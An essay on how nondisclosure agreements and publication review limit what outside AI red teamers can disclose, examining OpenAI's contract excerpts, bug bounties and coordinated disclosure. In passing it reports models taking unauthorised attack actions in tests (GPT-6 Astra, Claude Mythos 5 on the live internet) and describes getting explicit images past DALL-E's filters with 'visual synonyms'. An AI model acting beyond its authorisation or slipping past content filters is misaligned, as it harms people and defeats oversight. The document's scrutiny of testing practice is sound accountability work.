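# Nondisclosure agreements for AI red teamers and their effect on public scrutiny

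## Why are outside testers of AI models asked to sign nondisclosure agreements?

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a person from revealing information it defines as confidential. Businesses use NDAs when they have to show something private to an outsider, such as an investor or a manufacturer. AI developers use them with people who test their models before release. Testers get early access to a model and, in exchange, give up some freedom to talk about it.

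Much of this testing is red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or do harm. A red teamer might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or check whether it invents legal cases. Developers employ their own staff to do this, so why do they also invite outsiders?

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the company, lists four purposes of using outside testers. The first is to discover new risks. For example, testers of GPT-4o, a model that holds spoken conversations, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Outside testers also attack existing safeguards and contribute knowledge that staff may lack, as when scientists judged how well OpenAI's o1 models could plan biology experiments. Finally, their independence reduces conflicts of interest, "real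 or perceived".

An NDA can limit the value of independent testing, because an outsider's judgement can reassure the public only if the public hears it. Ahmad and colleagues treat disclosure about the testing as something a developer "might choose" to make. They also acknowledge other limits of red teaming. Models keep changing after release, so findings can become outdated. The work is expensive, and long exposure to harmful material can hurt testers. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge how dangerous an answer is. Finding a fault does not oblige anyone to fix it, and the paper concedes that red teaming needs outside standards of accountability for the risks it uncovers.

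### Who the testers are

Some external testers are individual experts. When OpenAI opened its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it invited chemists, lawyers, linguists and many others, with or without AI experience. Members might work as few as five hours a year. They would be paid and work under an NDA, and they might have to keep a project confidential "for an indefinite period".

Evaluation organisations test models with their own methods. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) write that METR measures how much substantial work a model can carry out, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Such organisations often see more than a single expert does. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some of them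 received versions of GPT-5 with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's written reasoning. Access is closer still in an embedded assessment, where outside staff work inside the developer.

Bug bounty participants look for faults, often in products already on the market, in the hope of a reward. OpenAI runs a safety bounty that covers, among other things, hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time.

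Government institutes also test models. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart has voluntary testing agreements with developers. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave government researchers access to models, training data and the classifiers that screen for harmful content. These institutes can publish under their own names. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors.

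### What is in the contract

An NDA first defines what is confidential. *Non-disclosure agreements* (2015), a British government guide for businesses, explains that a narrow definition might cover only documents marked "confidential", while a wider one covers whatever people say in meetings. For a tester, the important question is whether the definition covers the model's outputs and the tester's own notes. OpenAI's published terms cover both when the model is still unreleased.

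NDAs usually exclude information that is already public, that the tester already knew, that the tester lawfully got from someone else, or that the tester worked out independently. According to the British guide, nobody can enforce an NDA over information once it is public. A product launch therefore reduces what a tester must keep confidential, sometimes overnight.

The contract then limits what the tester may do with the information. The guide advises owners to state the permitted purpose as precisely as possible, since they can widen it later but not narrow it. For a red teamer, the purpose is normally to test the model and report to the developer. A scientist who used an unreleased model to draft a grant application could break that term even without disclosing anything to anyone.

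Publication review, which is less common in ordinary commercial NDAs but important in this field, gives the developer the right to read a tester's text before publication and to request changes, redact it or refuse approval. OpenAI says it reviews texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A developer has less control if it may only comment on the text. If the tester needs its written approval, the developer can block publication by not replying.

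The British guide describes terms of three or five years as common, with some know-how kept secret forever. Even three years is a long time in AI. A three-year agreement signed at the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023 would have run until March 2026, well after OpenAI released GPT-5.

Finally, an NDA gives the developer remedies if a tester breaches it. The World Intellectual Property Organization lists injunctions and money first among the remedies for a disclosed trade secret, and a developer suing over an NDA would usually seek the same things. An injunction is a court order that can stop a publication before it happens, while money is awarded afterwards. A developer can also penalize a tester without going to court by not choosing them again.

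People sometimes confuse NDAs with non-disparagement clauses, which are promises not to criticise a company, even if the criticism reveals no secret. A tester who says, a year after launch, that a public chatbot gives terrible medical advice would probably break a non-disparagement clause. She would not break an ordinary NDA, because anyone can ask the chatbot and see its answers. A tester who praises an unreleased model online would break an NDA without disparaging anyone.

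### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons for wanting some of this. The reasons differ in what they cover and in how long they last.

One reason is to protect trade secrets. Under the U.S. Code (2021), information counts as a trade secret only if it draws economic value from being secret and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A developer that showed its unreleased model to many outside testers without an NDA would risk losing this legal protection. WIPO's *Trade Secrets* therefore advises companies to have employees and business partners sign NDAs.

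Testing a model can reveal secret information about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. An evaluator who sees these numbers may be able to infer the model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

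A second worry is that testers will reveal products the developer has not yet announced. OpenAI told the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that more than 100 external red teamers with backgrounds in 29 countries had used versions of GPT-4o over several months before launch. Any of them could have told a competitor about it. Ahmad and colleagues also worry that early access may give the testers themselves a head start in research or business, though both concerns largely disappear once the product launches.

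Some outputs are still dangerous to publish after a model launches. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, and had them try out their own biological scenarios from start to finish. A transcript of a successful session might give readers instructions for causing harm. That is an excellent reason to withhold the transcript, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that the model gave experts useful help.

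Developers also need time to repair a fault before others exploit it. Red teamers working on DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past its filters with "visual synonyms", words for things that look like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. If a tester had posted the trick before the fix, others could have tried it on release day.

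This argument supports delaying publication but does not obviously support permanent silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, accept that publishing a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) too early can do serious harm. But they note that security researchers traditionally waited a few months for a fix before publishing, whereas some AI bounty terms require secrecy even about flaws the developer has already fixed. Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of one of its models does not use an NDA. Researchers agree on the timing with the company and may then publish.

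There is little public evidence of how often testers leak information. The nearest case that Hurel and colleagues offer is LLaMA, a model that Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023 and that soon appeared in full on a file-sharing network. But Meta had given those researchers the model itself, which testers don't have when they prompt a model through a developer's interface. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, acknowledge that some of the threats they map are hypothetical. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak proprietary information, and treat NDAs as one safeguard among several, alongside technical limits on access. An NDA would not have prevented the accident that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026, in which a misconfigured test environment at Irregular had let models reach the public internet.

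NDAs can also protect a developer's reputation, though developers tend not to advertise this reason. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage, if worrying behaviour becomes public, among the risks to developers of giving outsiders deeper access. WIPO gives the example of a company that still makes a substance by an outdated process and doesn't want its competitors to know. The process is common knowledge, so it isn't a trade secret, but the company includes it in its employees' confidentiality contracts anyway. This is fairly harmless in ordinary commerce, but in a safety test the embarrassing fact may be the one the public most needs to know.

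### Four things a tester might want to say

Whether an NDA keeps anything important from the public depends on what the tester would otherwise have said. It helps to distinguish four kinds of statement a tester might make.

A tester may want to say that they took part, though that alone tells the public very little. Some contracts make even their own terms confidential, but developers often reveal who tested a model. OpenAI, for example, links to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular.

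An NDA has the least to protect when a tester wants to describe what a released model does, since any user can run the same prompt. The obvious exceptions are hazardous text that the model produced and detailed instructions for an unfixed jailbreak.

The agreements can also cover how an unreleased version behaved, meaning a model, or a saved stage of one, that the public has never been able to use. Developers sometimes publish this information themselves. The GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's own report on the model's tests and risks, set answers from an early version beside the launch version's answers to the same prompts, as Sherwood News showed its readers. OpenAI chose those examples, and outsiders could not rerun the early version to see what else it would do.

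Finally, a tester may have information about the testing process, such as how many days the developer allowed, what access it gave, and whether it fixed the faults that testers reported.

The unreleased version and the process matter most to a claim that a developer rushed a release, because the claim concerns what happened before launch. Suppose a tester reports on Monday that a model will help plan a poisoning, and the developer launches on Friday. If the released model still helps, the public can discover the fault but not that the developer was warned, and the developer can call it an oversight. If the released model refuses, the public sees a safe product and cannot learn whether anyone checked the repair or merely blocked one prompt.

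Testing time matters for a similar reason. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only the obvious problems and usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. A clean result after one week is therefore much weaker evidence than a clean result after two months, and readers cannot judge it without knowing how long the testing lasted. The length of the Claude evaluations is public because Anthropic reported it in its system cards.

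An alarming account of an early version doesn't prove much by itself. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a version without its safeguards does not represent the product that users will get, and the purpose of testing is to find faults in time to fix them. To show that a release was rushed, a tester would have to establish that the fault was in the version they tested, that they reported it on a specific date, and that the developer launched without fixing it or without giving anyone time to check.

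The usual reasons for confidentiality apply more strongly to some of these facts than to others. An unreleased version may well contain trade secrets or produce dangerous text. The length of the testing period might reveal the release date before launch, but afterwards it is of little use to a competitor and no use to someone planning a poisoning. It is still confidential under a contract that covers everything the tester learns about the developer's business.

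## What do OpenAI's published contract terms let a tester say, and when?

Experts who applied to join OpenAI's Red Teaming Network in 2023 had little information about what they would later be free to say. OpenAI's call for members mentioned an NDA but did not include the agreement. Membership did not in itself stop experts from publishing research, provided they left out what they learned on OpenAI's projects.

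The NDA also applied to released models. OpenAI told members that it might ask them to test a model it had already deployed, and it mentioned no exception for that work. A member could therefore have to keep quiet about a chatbot that millions of people were using. OpenAI said it had published many red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts, though it chose which ones to publish.

On 19 November 2025, OpenAI added an appendix to its post on external testing, with three paragraphs from its agreements with outside testers. The first two call the tester a "Supplier" and seem to belong together. The third uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party" and seems to come from a different contract. This section calls them the supplier terms and the researcher terms. They differ considerably on what a tester may say.

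OpenAI calls the published paragraphs "illustrative excerpts" of its contracts. The researcher terms begin with a list of exceptions to "the foregoing" duties but omit the duties themselves. OpenAI does not say which testers signed which version, and it is unclear whether red teamers signed either. The excerpts come from contracts for pre-deployment assessments, in which outsiders gather evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the post containing them treats red teaming as a separate activity. They also predate the embedded assessments of November 2026, which have their own publication arrangements, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

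### The supplier terms

The supplier terms begin by letting the tester use her "work product", roughly whatever she creates or discovers on the job, for research, academic publication or education. In some cases she keeps this right, and in others OpenAI "licenses back" the right to her. A licence back makes sense only if OpenAI owns the work, so some testers apparently give OpenAI ownership of their findings and then get permission to use them.

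The permission covers only non-commercial use, and that use must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's prior written consent. The tester also needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing a text or showing it to others, even if it reveals nothing confidential. The published terms set no deadline for OpenAI to answer and do not limit its grounds for refusing.

The contract defines confidential information broadly. It includes any information about OpenAI's business, products, technology, research or suppliers that the tester comes across in connection with the job. It also includes her work product and the outputs of "Non-Public Models", which OpenAI has not released to the general public. The terms of the contract are confidential too, so she may not be free to show a journalist the clause that prevents her from commenting. Since November 2025, she has been able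 to point to OpenAI's post instead.

The supplier terms include most of the usual exceptions to confidentiality, such as the one for information that becomes public through no fault of the tester. They omit the exception for information the tester develops independently, and they have no end date.

A tester needs OpenAI's written approval to publish her work product even after a product launch. The released version stops being "non-public" on launch day, because that category depends on a model's status on the date she proposes to publish. But her work product is confidential in its own right, whichever model she used to produce it. OpenAI has less reason to refuse approval after the launch, though it can still do so.

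### The researcher terms

The researcher terms give a tester two ways out that the supplier terms lack.

One option is to wait. The tester's duty of confidentiality ends two years after each piece of information is disclosed. If OpenAI briefs a tester in March and tells her something else in May, she must keep the second item confidential for two months after her duty on the first ends. The start date is less clear for things that nobody tells her, such as a model's answer to a prompt she wrote. Disclosure might happen when OpenAI gives her access or when the answer appears on her screen. The difference is trivial in a two-week test, but some testers have access for months.

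Trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. The excerpt does not specify who decides which facts qualify, so a tester who wants to speak after two years has to guess, and risks a lawsuit if OpenAI disagrees. The details of how OpenAI trained a model could be valuable to a rival for many years, but a rival would probably gain little from learning that a long-replaced snapshot used to insult people. A model's written reasoning, which OpenAI lets some testers read, is harder to classify because a competitor might learn something from it about how the company trains its models.

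The trade-secret exception depends on commercial value rather than danger, and was apparently written with competitors in mind. A tester who has learned an efficient training method may have to keep it secret forever. A transcript in which a model without safeguards explains how to grow a pathogen is far more dangerous, but a tester who has one is free of the NDA after two years unless the transcript is also a trade secret. Other clauses, other laws or her own judgement may still restrain her.

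A tester can also publish information in non-commercial research or an academic publication without waiting or getting approval, if the information results from a version OpenAI has made generally available. She needs OpenAI's written approval before including information from any other version.

This rule is generous, but it applies only to certain kinds of publication. A journal article surely qualifies, a technical report on an evaluation organisation's website probably does, and a newspaper interview probably doesn't. A tester who wants to talk to the press about a released model would therefore do well to publish an article first, because its contents would then be public, and the researcher terms exempt public information in any setting.

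The researcher terms do include an exception for independent work, but it covers only work by people who have had no access to OpenAI's proprietary information. An evaluation organisation could meet this condition by giving the job to a new team without involving the old one, an option that an expert working alone doesn't have once she has seen such information.

### One tester on three dates

Suppose that on 1 March 2026 OpenAI gives a chemist access to two snapshots of a new model and tells her that she has ten working days. One is an early snapshot that turns out to help with planning a poisoning, and the other is a launch candidate with better safeguards. On 1 June OpenAI launches the candidate unchanged, and it never releases the early snapshot. Under the researcher terms, the two-year confidentiality period for everything OpenAI disclosed on 1 March 2026 ends on 1 March 2028, but nothing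 in the supplier terms changes on that date.

The table sets out what she may then say, on the most natural reading of the published wording.

| What she wants to say | Contract | Before launch | 2 June 2026 | After 1 March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I tested this model" | Supplier terms | Only with permission | Yes, if OpenAI has named her; otherwise doubtful | As on 2 June 2026 |
| | Researcher terms | Probably only with permission | Yes, if OpenAI has named her; otherwise doubtful | Yes |
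| What the released model does | Supplier terms | Only with written approval | Results from the job need approval | As on 2 June 2026 |
| | Researcher terms | Only with written approval | Yes, in non-commercial research | Yes, in any form, except trade secrets |
| How the early snapshot behaved | Supplier terms | Only with written approval | Only with written approval | Only with written approval |
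| | Researcher terms | Only with written approval | Only with written approval | Yes, except trade secrets |
| How OpenAI ran the testing | Supplier terms | Only with permission | Only with permission, unless OpenAI has published it | As on 2 June 2026 |
| | Researcher terms | Only with permission | Only with permission, unless OpenAI has published it | Yes, except trade secrets |

Whether she can say she took part is the least important question and one of the least certain. Before the launch, saying that she is testing a new model would reveal that the model exists. That problem disappears after the launch, but the supplier terms list OpenAI's "suppliers" among the subjects of confidential information, and she is one of them. If OpenAI names her in the system card, she can say she took part. If it doesn't, a cautious tester would ask OpenAI first. The researcher terms are hard to apply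 here because OpenAI did not publish the part that defines what the tester must keep secret. Whatever that part contains, her involvement in a test is unlikely to be a trade secret in 2028.

OpenAI has indicated that the chemist can open the released product on 2 June, type in her old prompt and publish the answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers what their outside evaluators could publish. OpenAI answered that evaluators who test the public version of a model on their own can publish without asking, but that anything they found while red teaming it before launch stays under NDA or needs prior approval. OpenAI gave nearly the same answer a year later for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and explained that the restriction protects confidential information.

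So the chemist cannot publish her notes from March, but she can do the work again. That works quite well if she only wants to warn people about a fault in the product, but it does not help her show that OpenAI knew about the fault in March.

OpenAI's answer also does not exactly match either contract. Under the supplier terms, a tester may use confidential information only for the job, and the prompts she wrote for the job are probably work product. On a strict reading, she breaks the contract if she runs her own prompt again, even on a public chatbot. OpenAI evidently did not read the clause that way when it filled in the survey. But a survey answer does not amend a contract, so a cautious tester might reasonably want the same assurance in a letter from OpenAI.

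The researcher terms, by contrast, are more permissive than the account OpenAI gave in the survey. Under these terms, whether a tester may publish results depends on which version they came from. The chemist tested the launch candidate in March, and OpenAI released that same candidate in June. Because that version is now generally available, she may publish her March results in a research paper without asking. By OpenAI's account in the survey, however, those results would still be under NDA because she obtained them before deployment. If her contract contains the published wording, she has the stronger argument, though she may still prefer to avoid a dispute.

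After launch, information about the testing process remains the most restricted. The researcher terms exempt results from a released version, but the fact that the chemist had ten working days is not such a result. She needs permission to disclose that fact before March 2028, unless OpenAI publishes it.

The separate confidentiality periods make this worse for anyone investigating a rushed release. Suppose that on 25 May 2026, a week before launch, OpenAI tells the chemist that it will not have time to fix a fault she reported. She may disclose the length of her test after 1 March 2028, but she has to keep that conversation confidential until 25 May 2028. Evidence of haste tends to come just before a launch, so under a rolling term a tester has to wait longer to reveal it than to reveal what she learned earlier.

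### Snapshots that OpenAI never releases

Under both contracts, testers may not discuss unreleased versions of a model just because OpenAI has launched it. The supplier terms include "versions and snapshots" in the definition of non-public models, and the researcher terms exclude results from any version that OpenAI did not make generally available. The chemist's early snapshot is therefore still non-public on 2 June, even though its successor is on sale under the same name. Under the supplier terms, the snapshot stays non-public indefinitely unless OpenAI releases it or its behaviour becomes public in some other way.

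Testers routinely work on such snapshots. OpenAI told the OECD that the red teamers for GPT-4o used snapshots from different stages of training and safeguard development. The outside assessors of GPT-5.5 received early checkpoints (saved stages of a model) as well as launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The "helpful-only" versions, which answer any request, are an extreme case. They are among the most informative versions for a safety test because refusals don't hide what the model can do. But a developer has strong reasons never to release them, so a tester's findings about them stay non-public however long the ordinary product has been on the market. The same is true of findings about a model that OpenAI tests and then decides not to launch.

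An early version can give a misleading picture of the finished product, which is a reason to make testers state clearly which version they tested. But it does not explain why a tester should need approval, two years after launch, to describe the early version accurately in a paper that also says OpenAI fixed the problem.

OpenAI does sometimes approve publication. In November 2025 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming work, after OpenAI had reviewed it. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, which OpenAI later identified as the final one. The report includes results from both. The early checkpoint, for example, failed all three attempts at each of two programming projects that would take a skilled person more than 20 hours. This shows that OpenAI will let testers discuss an unreleased checkpoint, though it would be stronger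 evidence of openness if the early checkpoint had done something alarming.

### Courts and regulators

Under the researcher terms, a tester may disclose information when the law or a court order requires it, but she must make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment or a protective order (a court order keeping evidence from the public), and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The published supplier terms have no such clause, though the full contract may.

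Neither excerpt shows an exception for a tester who goes to a regulator voluntarily. The chemist can hand over her notes on the early snapshot if a court orders her to, but nothing in the published wording permits her to write to a government agency after the launch because she worries that OpenAI never repaired the fault. Some laws protect certain reports whatever a contract says. The gap is significant because a court or agency can demand a document only if it has some reason to think the document exists, and when testing is confidential, the tester may be the only outsider who knows that it does.

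### How OpenAI has used its right of review

OpenAI says it wants testers to publish work that advances understanding of safety. It names three publications that it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy before they came out: METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's report on o1, and Irregular's assessment of GPT-5.

Confidentiality is easier to accept than accuracy as a reason for developers to review testers' reports. METR agrees that developers may reasonably check reports for the accidental release of sensitive technical details. A developer can also catch mistakes that an outsider would miss, such as a wrong setting or a result from the wrong checkpoint. But many findings in a safety test are judgements. A tester and a developer might disagree, for example, about whether a model gave a novice "meaningful" help with a biology experiment, and a developer with a right of approval can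 insist on its own view.

OpenAI gets to approve an evaluator's text, and it told the Future of Life Institute that it also has the final say over what appears in its own system cards. When OpenAI writes its own summary of an evaluator's findings, it sends the summary to the evaluator before release, but only to confirm the facts.

Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed in an online comment what OpenAI had removed from the GPT-5 report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions or tone. That is reassuring about the conclusions, but the interim report was part of the testing process, and readers have to take METR's word that the missing context was unimportant.

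The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report is more encouraging on this point, because it says a lot about how the evaluation was run. METR wrote that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, yet they approved a dated account of a two-week evaluation that did not go smoothly. On 12 November, a day after confirming which checkpoint was final, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. OpenAI would have cut that passage if it had been determined to hide every sign of hurry. It also did not use the review to delay the report for long, since the report came out the same month.

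Confidentiality also limited how much of the report's reasoning readers could check. METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months, measured by the length of the programming tasks they could complete half the time. Its own worst-case projection was a little under 13 and a half hours by April 2026. It then adopted a more cautious limit of 20 hours, which it considered too low to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying. METR wrote that confidential information from OpenAI had made it more confident in that limit. Readers can check the public part of the calculation but not the confidential information, so they have less reason than METR to believe the conclusion, even though nobody suppressed it.

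METR had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that the review covered confidentiality and intellectual property and did not extend to approving conclusions about risk. METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review, and it considered itself free to publish anything that depended only on access the public now has. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. METR (2026) repeated the warning the following June in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

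## What do other developers, bug bounties and government institutes require?

Anthropic publishes the rules of its security bug bounty, which rewards people who find vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. The May 2026 version is more liberal than OpenAI's supplier terms because Anthropic supports researchers' right to disclose what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. But researchers may not reveal even that a vulnerability exists until they have written confirmation from Anthropic. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no deadline for the confirmation. A researcher who never receives it is in much the same position as a tester waiting for OpenAI's approval.

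If a researcher finds a similar vulnerability in another company's product, Anthropic promises never to restrict her from reporting it to that company. It also promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules in good faith, though it decides for itself whether they have done so.

Anthropic's bounty excludes most of what red teamers look for, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to report these by email instead. It is unclear whether the publication rules apply to those emails.

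Other companies also treat security flaws and jailbreaks differently. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no policy for receiving vulnerability reports. Policies were far more likely to accept failures of traditional security goals (91%) than jailbreaks (27%). A company without a policy has not forbidden anyone to publish, but researchers cannot tell in advance how it will react.

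Google also runs a bounty for its AI products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and found that nine, including Google's, allow public disclosure. Google, too, sends complaints about harmful content to separate channels. The comparison includes no forms from Meta, Microsoft or xAI, so it doesn't show what those companies require. It also doesn't show what Google DeepMind requires of people who test unreleased models under contract, since a bounty's rules may differ from a tester's NDA.

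The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices that various members use or are considering. The Forum expects outside assessors to follow confidentiality agreements and to receive only the minimum information they need. It also says developers should protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

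Those demands are reasonable, but they don't specify who can read the results. The Forum does not suggest how long confidentiality should last or who should approve publication, and it lists protocols for sharing findings as future work. It also hopes that outside assessments will build confidence in developers' safety claims, which they can hardly do if they are unpublished.

The Forum considers open-ended assessments most valuable on models that developers have released or are about to release, because the findings then reflect real products. This technical recommendation could also help with publication, since testers who worked mainly on such models would have more results that the public could check after launch. Under OpenAI's researcher terms, they could also publish more of their results without asking permission.

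### Bounties for jailbreaks

The public safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 does not cover jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through private campaigns. The best documented of these campaigns concern biology, and participants must sign an NDA.

The task is to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets the model to answer a whole set of dangerous questions. OpenAI's 2025 contest for GPT-5 set ten questions on biology and chemistry, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five on biology. In both, the prompt had to work in a fresh chat without triggering moderation, and the first complete success would earn $25,000. Both contests had the same disclosure rule: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

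In July 2026 OpenAI turned the contest into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Participants still sign an NDA, but the announcement does not list what it covers. None of the three notices states how long the duty of confidentiality lasts or whether OpenAI will ever approve a publication, though the agreements themselves may.

OpenAI has an obvious reason to keep dangerous prompts and completions secret, but the 2026 contest rules also cover "findings" and "communications", which are much broader. Read literally, the rules would stop a participant who broke the model in August from revealing that a universal jailbreak exists, even if she withheld the prompt. If OpenAI replied that a repair would take three months, she could not reveal that either. A participant who tried for weeks and failed would also have to keep that reassuring finding to herself.

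The NDA requirement is odd because the contests concern publicly available models. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before testing in the 2025 contest began, and applicants to the current programme must already have ChatGPT accounts. Someone who never applied could find the same jailbreak without being bound by the bounty's NDA, though OpenAI's terms of use or her own judgment might still restrain her. An expert who joins gives up some freedom to discuss a public product in exchange for a chance at the reward.

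Because the programme is now ongoing, there is also no obvious date for the secrecy to end. Testing of GPT-5.5 stopped on 27 July 2026, but OpenAI did not announce that participants could then discuss their GPT-5.5 results.

Anthropic's bounties for testing safeguards are harder to assess. Anthropic announced the first in 2024. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a second, which offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated filter meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before Anthropic deployed the filter publicly, participants attacked it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When that bounty ended in May 2025, they moved to a new one that tested the system on Claude Opus 4.

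The 2025 announcement contains no confidentiality terms. Anthropic sent detailed instructions only to the people it selected, so an outsider can't tell whether they had to keep prompts and outputs secret, or for how long. Some secrecy seems likely, since the filter was unreleased. But Anthropic doesn't require an NDA from people who use its channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of one model.

When OpenAI launched its security bounty in 2023, TechTarget reported that researchers could not publicly disclose the vulnerabilities they submitted. It added that NDAs had long frustrated security researchers, who lost credit for their work when companies quietly patched the vulnerabilities. By 2026, Longpre and colleagues listed the same bounty as allowing public disclosure. OpenAI seems to have relaxed its rule for software vulnerabilities while keeping a strict rule for biological jailbreaks.

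### Disclosure with a deadline

Coordinated disclosure is security researchers' practice of waiting for a fix before they publish a bug. Usually, the researcher reports the bug privately and sets a deadline for publication in advance, so the software's owner can't prevent publication by ignoring the report.

Anthropic follows this practice when it finds bugs in other people's software, and its deadline has been 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline to 30 days for serious bugs and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. If criminals are already exploiting a bug, the target is seven days.

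The full rules are in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Suppose Anthropic reports a critical bug on 4 January 2027. If no patch appears, it aims to publish on 3 February, or on 17 February if the owner is making progress and asks for a 14-day extension. If the owner releases a patch on 14 January, Anthropic can disclose the bug then, but would generally withhold the full technical details until 13 February to give users time to install the patch. If the owner hasn't answered by 19 January, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

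Anthropic does not generally apply this policy to reports that outsiders make about Anthropic. It gives other companies a fixed period to repair their software, but researchers in its own bounty program must wait for a confirmation that has no deadline. OpenAI also treats the two cases differently. It reserves the right to disclose bugs it finds in other people's software if it sees a public interest in doing so, but its published contract terms do not give testers the same right over what they find in OpenAI's systems.

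Anthropic shortened its deadlines because AI has made repairs faster and because different models are increasingly likely to find the same bug. The second reason applies to jailbreaks too. If several people are likely to find the same jailbreak, silencing one of them protects the public only briefly and can leave users and other developers unaware of the danger.

The software system is difficult to copy for AI, however. Longpre and colleagues note that AI models behave probabilistically, so it is hard to say when a model is vulnerable or repaired. Most companies run their models as online services and can change them without users noticing, and outsiders may be unable to reproduce a fault after such a change. Some jailbreaks also work on several companies' models, so a repair by one developer does not make the jailbreak safe to publish.

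These difficulties are a better argument for flexible deadlines than for no deadlines. Anthropic's policy already allows extra time for complex repairs, and when a fault affects many projects, the company aims to warn all of them before publishing. A developer could offer its own testers similar terms and require permanent secrecy for instructions that would remain dangerous after a repair.

Even so, a deadline for disclosing faults would let testers discuss only part of the testing process. A tester could describe a fault in a released model, and perhaps say when she reported it, but she normally still couldn't reveal how many days she had for testing or how an abandoned snapshot behaved.

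### Reporting flaws in AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and co-authors, proposed adapting these practices to AI. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system that Longpre and colleagues presented the following year, builds on that work. It defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. This clearly includes jailbreaks, as well as many faults that involve no malicious attacker.

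Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They found that many AI researchers did not know where to report a flaw. They also found little evidence that developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors, even when rival models might have the same weakness.

Reporters using FLARE-AI first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI diverts reports of such material to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Reporters then enter only the relevant details, and the system produces a report that other organisations' software can read. They can keep the report or send it to several developers, public agencies and incident databases at once.

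This could make a flaw harder to hide, since other organisations would know about it besides the developer. But Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI for deployed systems and for people who are free to report. A tester under an NDA would probably break her contract by sending the report to an incident database or a rival developer. FLARE-AI also doesn't settle when flaws should be disclosed, and Longpre and colleagues ask policymakers to consider how disclosure deadlines should balance research against preventing harm. They have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting.

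Researchers may also fear that a developer will sue them or close their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safe harbours that would protect good-faith testers from both, provided they disclose responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Even without legislation, developers can publicly permit testing of their models and promise not to retaliate against people who report faults. For contracted testers, that promise would have to include not denying them future work in retaliation.

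### Government institutes

Government testers have published findings that developers would probably have preferred to keep private. On 4 August 2026, Britain's AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged the incident in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

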